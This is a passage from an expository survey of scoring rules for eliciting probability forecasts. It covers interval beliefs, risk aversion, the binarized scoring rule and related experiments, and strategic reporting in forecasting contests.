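The organiser can't just add the two scores, because the forecaster would then face one worst case instead of two. An honest report of 60–80% would have a worst expected total of 1.52, while reporting 60% for both ends would have 1.48. Seidenfeld and colleagues make the same point with the vacuous belief, where the honest report totals 2 in any weather and a report of exactly 50% totals 1.5.

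They therefore make the score *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The forecaster minimises the lower-end score first, and the upper-end score only breaks ties. Either score could come first, because each depends on a different end of the range. With several events, the organiser ranks two scores for each event.

Paying people this way is hard because the two penalties combine into a single sum of money. Tossing a coin to decide which penalty to charge doesn't help if the forecaster looks for the worst case of the whole arrangement, since the expected penalty is then half that sum. The method works only if the forecaster treats one score as infinitely more important than the other or thinks about the two separately.

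The method also fails for people with a different attitude. Someone who averages the two ends of the range will state 70% as both ends. Someone who judges reports by the best case will state 80% as the lower end and 60% as the upper. Seidenfeld and colleagues, however, extend the result to forecasters who keep only the reports that are best at some probability in the range, and then apply worst-case reasoning to those.

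### Asking which forecasts are acceptable

Schervish and colleagues keep an ordinary strictly proper rule and drop the assumption that the organiser wants one best report. A forecaster with a range may find many precise forecasts acceptable, so the organiser asks for all of them. The answer depends on what counts as acceptable:

- Under *E-admissibility*, a forecast is acceptable if it is the best one at some probability in the belief.
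- Under *maximality*, it is acceptable unless some other forecast has a lower expected penalty at every probability in the belief.
- Under worst-case reasoning, it is acceptable if its highest expected penalty is as low as possible.

| Belief about rain | E-admissibility | Maximality | Worst case, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 60–80% | 60–80% | 60% |
| 30–80% | 30–80% | 30–80% | 50% |
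| Either 50% or 90% | 50% and 90% only | 50–90% | 50% |

E-admissibility returns the belief itself, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. Maximality returns the *closed convex hull*, which is the belief with its gaps filled and its endpoints included. In the last row, a forecast of 70% is not the best at either 50% or 90%, but no other forecast is closer to both, so maximality does not rule it out.

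Worst-case reasoning gives a single forecast. Under squared error, a forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains, so a worst-case reasoner chooses 50% if the range contains it and otherwise chooses the end of the range nearest to it. The forecast with equal penalties depends on the rule. Schervish and colleagues give a strictly proper rule with penalties of 1 − 3r² + 2r³ if it rains and 2r³ if it doesn't. These are equal at about 58%, so someone with the range 30–80% would report 58% instead of 50%. The answers from E-admissibility and maximality don't depend on which strictly proper rule is used.

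Filling the gaps between experts' distributions can change what they agree on. Suppose two experts agree that events A and B are independent, but one gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2 and the other 0.6 and 0.8. Filling the gap adds the even mixture of their distributions, which gives A a probability of 0.5, but 0.56 if B happens. The events are no longer independent in that mixture, though both experts think they are. Schervish and colleagues therefore prefer E-admissibility, and they use their infinite-sum score to extend it to sets of joint distributions.

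Worst-case reasoning gives strange results when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose someone who knows nothing about tomorrow has to forecast whether it will be cold, mild or hot, and the organiser adds up the squared errors of the CDF. The report with the smallest worst-case penalty gives half the probability to cold, half to hot and none to mild. Its penalty is 0.5 in any weather, while equal probabilities would have a penalty of 0.56 on a cold or hot day. If the forecaster then learns that it won't be cold, updating this report makes hot certain, but a new worst-case report would give mild and hot equal probabilities.

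A single report can't show the whole acceptable set. A forecaster who submits 66% could believe exactly 66%, 60–80% or 50–90%. The organiser has to ask for the full list, and an ordinary score gives the forecaster no incentive to make it complete. If the organiser scores one number drawn at random from the list, any spread in the list raises the expected squared error, as it does for second-order reports, so listing only 70% does better than listing everything from 60% to 80%. Schervish and colleagues use the general version of this fact in their proof, where a randomised forecast always does worse than some other forecast. Their method lets an organiser interpret a complete list, but depends on the forecaster's goodwill to get one.

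### Scoring the bets a belief endorses

Konek replaces strict propriety with two other requirements. For any inconsistent belief, some other belief should beat it whatever happens. For every consistent set of probabilities, there should be some score under which nothing beats it.

The bets that Konek scores can be any list of gains and losses, one for each outcome. A set of probabilities endorses a bet if the bet's expected payoff is at least zero at every probability in the set. Suppose a bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 2 if it doesn't. At 70% its expected payoff is 0.1, so a belief of exactly 70% endorses it. At 60% the payoff is −0.2, so the range 60–80% doesn't. The range therefore misses a gain of 1 if it rains, while the precise belief leads to a loss of 2 if it stays dry.

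With three or more outcomes, the endorsed gambles contain more information than a separate range for each outcome, because they determine the whole set of probabilities up to its closed convex hull. This answers the objection about unknown dice, which was based on the assumption that accuracy depends only on the separate ranges.

Suppose the organiser counts accepting a losing gamble as k times worse than missing a winning one (k was 3 in the earlier example). In the version for a single yes/no event, each report that no other report beats is a range from the odds of some probability p divided by k to those odds multiplied by k. That range is the best report for someone whose probability is p.

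| k | Best report for a belief of exactly 50% | Best report for a belief of exactly 71% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 1.63 | 38–62% | 60–80% |
| 3 | 25–75% | 45–88% |

An organiser who sets k to 1.63 makes 60–80% an unbeaten report for someone who holds that range, which meets Konek's second requirement. But the same score leads someone who believes exactly 71% to report 60–80%, so the organiser still can't tell the two people apart.

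For three outcomes, Konek shows that a score with a constant k above 1 leaves only consistent sets unbeaten. Another method starts from almost any closed, convex set of probabilities and builds a score under which that set is unbeaten. Konek calls the construction "lamentably baroque", and the claim that it also rules out every inconsistent set rests on two conjectures that the paper doesn't prove. An organiser can't use the score to discover a set, because they have to know the set before they can build the score. The construction matters more for the philosophical question of whether accuracy can ever permit a range.

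### Scoring the decisions that follow from a range

Fröhlich and Williamson argue that nobody can evaluate a range without knowing what it is for and where the data come from. Their score works in four steps:

1. The user lists the available actions and the loss from each action in each outcome.
2. Given the reported range, the user takes the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss.
3. The penalty is the loss that this action brings when the outcome is known.
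4. The forecaster judges a report by its highest expected penalty over all the probabilities that the world might use.

In step 4, the range describes variation in the world, not the forecaster's ignorance. The chance of rain varies between 60% and 80% from day to day or place to place. A truthful report then does at least as well as any other for every list of actions and losses.

It doesn't always do better. If the user's action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, a user given 60–80% names 60%, just as if the forecaster had reported 60%. But the range can change the decision of a user who has to choose whether to cancel an outdoor event. Suppose cancelling costs 7, and going ahead costs 10 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. Given 60–80%, going ahead could cost 8 on average, so the user cancels. Given exactly 60%, going ahead costs 6 on average, so the user goes ahead.

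| Report, when the chance of rain varies over 60–80% | Worst expected squared error | Worst expected loss on the event |
|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 0.24 | 7 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 7 |

No single probability does as well as the range on both decisions, since only 60% reaches 0.24 on the first, and it does worse than the range on the second. Fröhlich and Williamson prove more generally that for any false set whose closed convex hull differs from the true set's, there is some decision in which the true set has a strictly lower worst-case loss. So a forecaster who doesn't know which decision the user faces has a reason to report the range. They also show that when the decision is known, the best report is often a single probability, the one in the set that makes the task hardest.

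### A good score without good calibration

Organisers can also compare ranges with a record of outcomes. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls a series of ranges calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Ten forecasts of a 60–80% chance of rain pass if it rains on six, seven or eight of the ten days. Ten forecasts of 0–100% always pass, so this test doesn't reward precision.

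Fröhlich and Williamson define calibration through insurance. In their setup, the forecaster covers the user's losses in return for a premium equal to the worst-case expected loss according to the forecast. The forecast is calibrated if the premium exactly covers the average loss in the worst case that the world allows.

Alice loses 1 if she carries an umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she carries it and it stays dry. She carries it whether the forecast chance of rain is 60–80% or exactly 80%, so both forecasts get the same score. But the 80% forecast implies an expected loss of 1.20, while the 60–80% forecast implies one as high as 1.40. If the chance of rain can be as low as 60%, only the range has the right premium.

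With precise probabilities, the forecast with the best score is also calibrated, but with sets of probabilities, the best score and calibration can conflict. For example, suppose half of all days have an east wind and half a west wind, and the climate has two phases. In one phase it rains on 50% of east-wind days and 10% of west-wind days, and in the other phase the figures are reversed. The forecaster sees the wind but not the phase.

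| Forecast | Expected squared error, either phase | Error that the forecast implies | Worst expected error on east-wind days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 10–50% every day | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The single number has the better score, but on east-wind days during the rainier phase its error averages 0.29, above the 0.21 that the forecast implies. An insurer who charged 0.21 on those days would lose money. A user given the range acts on 50% and has a loss of 0.25 in any weather, as the forecast implies. Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the forecast with the best score can imply too low a premium even across all days. They also prove that the range containing every probability consistent with what the forecaster has seen is always calibrated, and that no other calibrated forecast based on the same information implies a lower loss.

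They tested this on American survey data, predicting whether a person has a job and treating the 50 states as 50 possible worlds. The range forecast combined 50 models, one fitted to each state. They tried four weightings of the two kinds of mistake. On new data, the range had a higher loss in the worst state under every weighting than a precise model trained for that weighting (0.127 versus 0.105 in one case). But the range almost never predicted losses that were too low, while some precise models were "wildly overoptimistic".

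This approach doesn't suit someone who thinks rain has one fixed probability and knows only that it lies between 60% and 80%. Fröhlich and Williamson say a proper score should lead to the fixed probability itself in this case. They suspect earlier attempts ended in impossibility theorems because those attempts tried to reward ignorance about a single true probability.

### A lottery over ways of combining the two ends

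In Singh and colleagues' method, the user tells the forecaster how they will combine the two ends of the range into one probability. The user then acts on that probability and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting gain or loss. In the simplest case, the action is again to name a number, and the forecaster's penalty is that number's squared error.

A fixed rule for using the range doesn't work. If the user always takes the midpoint, the reports 60–80%, 50–90% and exactly 70% all lead to 70% and get the same penalty whatever the weather. Singh and colleagues call such a rule a dictatorship, because one probability in the range determines the decision and the forecaster can report that one alone. They prove that announcing any single rule fails if the rule respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action is better under every probability in the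 range.

One solution is to announce a lottery over rules for turning a reported range into a single probability, and to draw the rule only after the report. For example, the user might draw a weight w uniformly between 0 and 1 and act on (1 − w) × lower end + w × upper end. A report of exactly 70% gives 70% in every draw, but an honest report of 60–80% gives 60% when w is 0 and 80% when w is 1.

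The forecaster is supposed to use the same weights to judge their own payoff. If the draw is w, a forecaster who holds 60–80% calculates the expected penalty as if the chance of rain were 0.6 + 0.2w. For each draw, an honest report then leads the user to name the number that is best for the forecaster. If a is the error in the reported lower end and b the error in the upper end, a misreport adds (a² + ab + b²)/3 to the expected penalty, which is zero only when both errors are zero. For this forecaster, reporting exactly 70% adds 0.0033. Singh and colleagues simulated a forecaster who holds 40–60%. With a fixed weight of one half, reporting exactly 50% did as well as the honest report, but under the lottery the honest report was the only best one.

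The method depends on the assumption that the forecaster changes probabilities to match the draw. The table compares this assumption with two other ways of judging the same lottery.

| Report | Average penalty if it rains | Average penalty if it stays dry | Expected, using the drawn weights | Expected, at 70% throughout | Expected, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–80% | 0.093 | 0.493 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.253 |
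| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.220 | 0.220 | 0.240 |

A report of exactly 70% has a lower penalty, averaged over the draws, than the honest range, whether or not it rains. So someone who compares average penalties in each kind of weather will not report the range, and neither will a worst-case reasoner, who prefers 60%. The lottery alone doesn't escape the impossibility proof, because before the draw each report still has only two average penalties, one for rain and one for no rain. The honest report is best only because of the drawn weights.

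Singh and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a forecaster with a range can't resolve it alone and needs an outside rule. That is plausible if the forecaster has no view about where in the range the probability lies and is willing to adopt the user's weights. But sharing the user's payoff doesn't make a forecaster adopt those weights. A user who writes the objective of a forecasting program could build them in.

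### What the user of the forecast has to do

| Method | What the user has to settle | What comes back from someone who holds 60–80% |
|---|---|---|
| Two ranked scores | That the forecaster reasons from the worst case, and treats one score as having absolute priority | 60–80% |
| List of acceptable forecasts | What "acceptable" means, and whether to trust that the list is complete | 60–80%, if the forecaster cooperates |
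| Konek's scores | How much worse it is to accept a bad gamble than to miss a good one | A range whose width reflects that choice |
| Worst-case decision scores | Which decisions the forecast will serve, and that they will follow the worst case | 60–80%, or any report that leads to the same actions |
| Lottery over combinations | The odds of the lottery, and that the forecaster accepts the drawn weights | 60–80% |

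The ranked scores, the list and Konek's scores give the user a range but no rule for making decisions with it. For the outdoor event, a user who goes by the worst case will cancel, while one who goes by the midpoint will find the two options exactly equal.

Fröhlich and Williamson's method settles in advance how to act on a range, but only for users who are willing to act on the worst case every time. The lottery requires the user to act on whatever combination comes up. If the range is 60–80% and the weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the event organiser would cancel on half of the draws and go ahead on the other half, even though the forecast is the same.

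## Do risk aversion and misunderstanding spoil truthful reports?

Proofs that forecasters do best by reporting honestly usually assume that they care only about the average payment and can see which report maximises it. Real forecasters may dislike risk or misunderstand the payment scheme.

### A certain payment against an honest report

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an investor who pays an analyst to state the probability that a project will succeed. The payment is 100 × (1 − squared error). An analyst who believes the probability is 0.75 and reports it receives 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer the certain 75.

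Economists describe a person's attitude to risk with a *utility function*, a curve that shows how much they value each amount of money. For a *risk-averse* person the curve flattens, because an extra dollar matters less the more they have. The table gives the report with the highest expected utility for several analysts who all believe the probability is 0.75.

| Analyst's attitude | Best report |
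|---|---|
| Cares only about the average payment | 0.75 |
| Utility is the square root of the payment | 0.69 |
| Utility is the logarithm of the payment | 0.66 |
| Cares only about the worst outcome | 0.50 |

Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that a risk-averse forecaster's best report lies between their belief and one half, and that it moves closer to one half as the forecaster becomes more risk-averse. This holds under every strictly proper rule for a yes/no event that pays the same in both outcomes for a report of one half, including the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules.

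Risk aversion pulls reports toward one half only because one half is the riskless report under these rules. If the investor adds 50 to every payment after a failure, a report of 0.75 pays 93.75 in both outcomes. The analyst who believes 0.75 then has no reason to lie, but a risk-averse analyst who believes 0.5 does best to report more than 0.5. Chambers and colleagues show that the best report is also a compromise between the belief and the riskless report for much more general preferences. They also prove that the quadratic rule distorts reports the least for two common families of utility functions.

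Paying more doesn't reliably make reports more truthful. Armantier and Treich show that multiplying all payments by the same number leaves the best report unchanged for some utility functions, including the square root. If people's relative risk aversion rises with the amounts, larger payments push their reports closer to one half. In an experiment with events based on two ten-sided dice, larger payments increased the distortion. Participants who answered for hypothetical money gave less distorted but noisier reports.

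### Hedging

A forecaster may also have a financial stake in the event. Suppose the analyst whose utility is the square root of money will get a bonus of 100 if the project succeeds. Extra money is then worth more to the analyst if the project fails, so the best report falls from 0.69 to 0.63. An analyst with the same bonus who believes 0.5 does best to report 0.41. Armantier and Treich found that participants with such a stake reported lower probabilities. When participants could also bet on the event, those who bet more distorted their reports more. In theory, someone who can bet may give the same report over a whole range of beliefs.

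Asking several scored questions can create the same problem, because a forecaster can use one answer to insure against a low payment on another. Suppose that in the morning a forecaster reports a 90% chance of rain, and the organiser pays 100 × (1 − squared error), which is 99 if it rains and 19 if it doesn't. By evening the forecaster believes the chance is 50%, and the organiser asks again. If both answers pay, a forecaster with square-root utility does best to report 44%, because this raises the total on a dry day. A forecaster who cares only about the average payment would still report 50%.

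The usual remedy is to pay for only one question, drawn at random after all the answers are in. Payments from different questions then can't accumulate, so an expected-utility maximiser treats each question as if it were the only one. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, caution that this relies on the *independence axiom* of expected-utility theory, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of the two is better. In their own experiment, each person answered only one paid question. Random payment doesn't remove any stake the forecaster holds outside the experiment.

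### Adjusting the payments or the reports

If the organiser knows the forecaster's utility function, they can correct for risk aversion by paying an amount whose utility is proportional to the original score. For square-root utility, the payment becomes 100 × (1 − squared error)². The analyst who believes 0.75 then gets 87.89 or 19.14 for reporting it, depending on the outcome, and 56.25 for reporting 0.5. The square roots of these amounts are 9.375, 4.375 and 7.5, one tenth of the original payments, so honest reporting has the highest expected utility.

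The adjustment backfires if the organiser assumes the wrong utility function for the analyst. An analyst who cares only about the average payment expects 70.70 from reporting honestly under the squared formula, but 75 from reporting that success is certain.

Liu and Saona work out the case of *exponential utility*, −e^(−θz) for a payment z, where a larger θ means more risk aversion. Adding a fixed sum to every outcome doesn't change the choices of people with this utility, so the organiser doesn't need to know how rich the forecaster is. Such a forecaster minimises the expected value of e^(−θz), which therefore acts as a penalty, and the payments are proper exactly when these penalties come from the tangents to a dome. So an organiser can take any proper penalty L that is always positive and pay −ln(L)/θ.

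An organiser who doesn't know θ can try to elicit it with a two-step procedure from Chambers and colleagues, in which the forecaster truthfully reports both a risk-aversion parameter and a belief. Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed in 2009 keeping the payments unchanged and correcting the reports instead. The organiser first asks about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls. If a person reports 69% when the chance is 75%, the organiser treats a later report of 69% as a belief of 75%. This works only if people distort reports about a project in the same way as reports about dice.

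### What fixed payments can reveal when risk attitude is unknown

According to Liu and Saona, Nicolas Lambert showed in 2011 that if the organiser knows nothing about the forecaster's attitude to risk, payments fixed in advance for each report and outcome can generally elicit only whether the forecaster thinks an event is more likely than not.

Risk aversion affects the choice between the payments for reporting 0.75 and a certain 75. Someone who cares only about the average payment takes the risky payments when their belief is above 0.625, while someone with square-root utility takes them only when it is above 0.667. An organiser who sees only the choice can't tell which threshold applies.

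The threshold is the same for everyone if the two options pay the same two amounts for opposite outcomes. One option might pay 100 after success and 20 after failure, and the other the reverse. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and whose belief is a probability, picks the option that pays more for the more likely outcome.

Liu and Saona reach a similar conclusion for exponential utility. Apart from some freedom in how the rule treats reports of certainty, the only rules that are proper for every θ either ignore the report or pay one fixed amount when the outcome reported as more likely happens and a lower fixed amount when it doesn't.

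### Paying in chances of a prize

If the organiser can use random draws, exact probabilities become elicitable again. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, propose the following method, which a journal published in 2013:

1. The forecaster reports a probability, and the organiser observes the outcome.
2. The organiser draws a number evenly between 0 and 1.
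3. The forecaster wins a fixed prize if the squared error is below that number, and otherwise gets nothing.

The chance of winning the prize is 1 minus the squared error. The analyst who believes 0.75 has an average chance of 81.25% with an honest report and 75% with a report of 0.5. Since the analyst gets either the prize or nothing, a higher chance of winning is always better, whatever the shape of the utility function.

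Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf used lottery tickets to control for risk attitudes in 1979, and Allen used the idea to elicit the probability of an event in 1987. Hossain and Okui extend it to other penalties, provided the penalty never exceeds the largest number the organiser can draw. Absolute error then elicits the median, and a strictly proper score for distributions elicits a whole distribution. Hossain and Okui also show that the method works under some alternatives to expected-utility theory, including prospect theory. But it fails when the forecaster has a stake in the event. Karni and Safra proved in 1995 that no scoring rule can elicit the probability in that case unless the organiser knows the forecaster's utility function completely.

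In 2009, Edi Karni proposed a different lottery, often called *matching probabilities*. It works like the lottery that elicited people's confidence in a stated probability, except that the prize depends on the event itself. If a random number x is at or below the report, the forecaster wins if the event happens, and otherwise wins with chance x. On average, a misreport lowers the chance of winning by half the squared difference between report and belief, which is half the reduction under the binarized rule.

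The matching probabilities method relies on people caring only about their chance of winning. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* finds that people also like to bet on their own ability. Under this method, people's reported beliefs about themselves were 18% higher than their true beliefs, because a higher report makes it more likely that the prize depends on their own performance.

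### Why whole distributions suffer less

Risk aversion can seriously distort the probability people report for a single event. In *Scoring Rules for Subjective Probability Distributions*, Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2012; journal version 2017) found a much smaller effect when people report a distribution over many ranges under a quadratic rule. They assume that people have subjective probabilities and maximise expected utility, with levels of risk aversion common in experiments.

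Risk aversion distorts reports less when the payments vary less. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster does best by multiplying the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, a forecaster with square-root utility, a top payment of $50 and a belief of 0.75 in a single event does best by reporting 0.69. That report pays $45 if the event happens and $26 if it doesn't. The report falls below 0.75 because an extra dollar is worth about a third more in the second case.

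Now suppose the belief covers ten ranges, with probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 15, 18, 18, 15, 10, 5 and 2%. The payment is $25 plus $25 times the score, as in the 2014 experiment, so it varies only between about $23 and $30, and an extra dollar is worth nearly the same whichever range occurs. The best report lowers each 18% to 17.4% and raises each 2% to 2.2%, and the standard deviation rises by less than 3%. The mean doesn't change because the belief is symmetric.

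The distortion is larger again if the belief is concentrated. A forecaster who gives 75% to one range and 25% to another faces the same payments as for a single event, and does best to report 69% and 31%.

The 2014 experiment tested the prediction on 126 students at Georgia State University. In each of four sessions, students watched a cage of 100 red and white balls spin ten times, then divided 100 tokens among ten ranges for the percentage of red balls. About half earned money directly, and the rest earned points that raised their chance of winning a larger prize. If risk aversion hardly affects reported distributions, the two groups should give similar answers. Their average estimates differed by 2.07 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But risk aversion mainly affects the spread of the reports, which a comparison of averages doesn't measure.

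### What people do when they see the incentives

Reports under the quadratic rule tend to cluster near the middle, which economists came to blame on risk aversion. The binarized rule should have solved this problem. In Hossain and Okui's experiments, it produced reported probabilities closer to the true ones than the quadratic rule did, but the two rules did equally well for means.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule more strictly. A computer chose a red or a blue urn and told participants the chance that it had chosen the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80%. Participants then reported the chance of red, so they only had to repeat the number on the screen to answer honestly. The table shows the chances of winning the $8 prize when red has an 80% chance.

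| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Groups of about 60 students each answered ten such questions. All the groups faced the same payment rule and read that an honest report gave them the best chance of winning, but they got different details about the incentives. For any report they considered, one group saw their chance of winning if red and their chance if blue. A second group saw the same and also had a calculator for their overall chance of winning. A third read only a description of the random draws, and a fourth got no further details.

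| Information about incentives | False reports, all questions | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% | False reports shaded towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description of the draws | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

The last two columns cover only questions where the chance wasn't 50%. In the group that saw the chances of winning, 15% of participants were truthful on all ten questions, compared with 50% of those who got no details. A fifth group got no details at first but learned after each question the chance of winning their report had given them. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

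Risk aversion doesn't explain these errors, since the binarized rule removes its effect in theory and participants' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Danz and colleagues suspect that some people fail to combine their chances of winning under the red and blue urns, and that others want to be protected whichever urn comes up. Moving from an honest 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if it is blue, which looks attractive to someone who forgets that blue is much less likely. One participant wrote that they stayed at 50% because that gave a 75% chance of winning with either urn. A 10-point misreport lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents.

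In a further test, 162 people chose directly among the pairs of lottery chances, with a 20% or 30% chance that the red lottery would count. Nobody asked them for a belief or told them which choice was best. Most didn't pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and many of their errors were again towards the pair with equal chances. Under the quadratic rule, false reports also rose from 25.6% to 39.2% when participants saw the incentives.

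These errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Among participants who got no details of the incentives, women's estimates were 15 points lower than men's for the same performance. Among those who were given the details, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, mainly because the men's reports were closer to the middle.

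Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirm the bias towards the centre. They reanalysed the original laboratory data, so their result supports the statistics but doesn't show that new participants would behave the same way.

### Distributions that are too narrow

A pull towards the centre makes a report about a single event less confident. With a distribution over a quantity, it can move probability into the middle of the scale and make the report more confident than the underlying belief.

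In *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020), 379 people bid in an auction against a computer. In the main version, the computer was equally likely to bid any whole number from 1 to 100, and participants knew this. They then stated the probability that its bid would fall in each of five equal ranges. The correct answer was 20% for each, but 72.6% of participants gave something else. The average answers across the five ranges were 14, 23, 28, 21 and 14%, and 54.4% of participants gave answers with a single peak in the middle range or one next to it.

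The experiment used a quadratic rule, but the instructions advised participants on honest reporting without giving the formula. Risk aversion cannot explain the result, because for someone who thinks all five ranges are equally likely, reporting honestly also carries no risk. Crosetto and colleagues also considered whether participants overstated the chance of high computer bids to insure against losing the auction, but only 9 of the 379 answers fitted that pattern exactly. People who had first failed questions about the even distribution answered similarly to those who hadn't. Participants who expected higher bids from the computer also tended to bid more themselves, which suggests that some of them believed what they reported.

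People may also start from an answer the form suggests. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, shows that reports depend on an uninformative default built into the elicitation design, in settings ranging from the laboratory to sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations. This happened even when the incentives were sound in theory and in practice.

### Is the rule at fault, or the instructions?

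*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule, matching probabilities and plain questions with no reward for accuracy. Both rewarded methods took participants more time and effort than the plain questions. The binarized rule also led to systematically larger errors, and matching probabilities led to somewhat larger ones. Participants who were better at reasoning with probabilities did better under matching probabilities, but not under the binarized rule.

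Defenders of incentives can reply that the instructions may have caused the false reports. In the urn experiment, every group had the same payment rule, yet false reports varied from 22% to 42% depending on what participants saw. The calculator also removed the systematic pull towards 50%. Danz and colleagues kept the explanation short, as most experimenters do, and concede that more training might have improved understanding.

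The calculator group still gave false reports on about 40% of the questions where the chance wasn't 50%, twice the rate of the group that got no details. Hiding the payments reduces errors, but people are then trusting the organiser's advice rather than responding to the incentives. It also doesn't always produce accurate reports. Crosetto and colleagues' participants never saw the formula, and some of their reports were still inaccurate.

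Sometimes the question itself is hard to understand, as when an experimenter asks what share of participants cooperated in a game. Healy notes in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that a belief about a share is a distribution from 0 to 100%, so the respondent has to guess whether to report its mean, median or mode. Healy recommends asking instead for the probability that one randomly chosen participant cooperated.

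Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision in return for clearer incentives. An organiser can ask which outcome is most likely and pay a prize if it happens. If a decision depends on whether a probability is above 30%, the organiser can ask only whether it is. In the original study of gender and competition, participants earned $1 for correctly guessing their rank. Their answers showed the gap in confidence that disappeared when participants saw the binarized rule's incentives.

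## What if the forecaster wants to win a contest or can affect the outcome?

Under a proper score, forecasters do best by reporting their true beliefs if they care only about their own expected penalty and cannot influence the event. Most forecasting contests break the first condition, because they give prizes only to the forecasters with the best scores. Economic and public health forecasts often break the second, because people's responses to them can change the outcome.

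### Beating a rival

Two forecasters both believe that the chance of rain is 60%, and the one with the lower squared error wins a prize. If both report 60%, they tie, and each wins half the time. If one reports 61% instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, so with probability 0.6. The rival can answer with 62%, and so on until both report 100%. They then tie again, and neither gains by moving, because a lower report wins only if it stays dry, which has probability 0.4.

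Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with different beliefs. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 80% and her opponent reports 90%, an honest report wins only if it stays dry, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting anything above 90% raises her chance of winning to 80%.

With more contestants, some do better at the opposite extreme. Suppose ten forecasters all believe 60%, six of them report 100% and four report 0%. Each wins with probability 0.1. Anyone who switches sides wins less often, and anyone who reports 60% never wins, because somebody else is always exactly right. Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, prove that with enough contestants who share a belief, every equilibrium they consider consists only of reports of 0% or 100%, even with several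 events. As the number of contestants grows, the distribution of reports approaches the shared belief about the joint outcome. If everyone thinks a front is equally likely to bring rain to both of two towns or to neither, about half the contestants predict rain in both and the rest predict rain in neither. An organiser could then recover the belief from all the reports together, but not from any single one.

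The same incentive distorts longer reports. Suppose an honest rival gives dry, rain and snow probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A forecaster with the same belief who reports 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 has a lower Brier penalty unless it snows, and so wins 80% of the time.

When the forecast is a distribution over a quantity, a forecaster can improve the chance of winning by making it too narrow. If both forecasters believe in a standard normal distribution and the rival reports it, a bell curve with a slightly smaller spread wins about 60% of the time under the CRPS and 68% under the logarithmic rule. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who can report any shape can win 95% of the time by cutting off the outer 5% of the curve and scaling up the rest. The penalty is infinite if the outcome falls in the missing tails, but in a contest that is no worse than losing narrowly.

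Forecasters may care about both their score and their rank. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that, in a model of this situation, a competitive forecaster should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. For example, suppose a forecaster earns 1 minus the squared error, plus a bonus of 1 for beating a rival whose report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The best report is then twice the forecaster's belief, minus 50 percentage points, so someone who believes 60% should report 70%.

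Such forecasters look overconfident even if their beliefs are well calibrated, since events happen 60% of the time when they report 70%. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who understands the incentives can correct for them. In the example, the decision maker can infer a belief of 60% from a report of 70%, but everyone who believes 75% or more reports 100%, so the decision maker can't tell those beliefs apart. Lichtendahl and Winkler also propose joint scoring rules, which share business among the forecasters, and prove that these rules are strictly proper.

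### Do more questions restore honesty?

Luck matters less over more questions, so many organisers assume that strategic reporting fades as contests get longer. *Who has the best probabilities* (2025) calculates that over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. But forecasters in second or third place near the end of a contest have reason to gamble. One who believes the next match has a 55% chance of one result and a 45% chance of another may report the first as certain.

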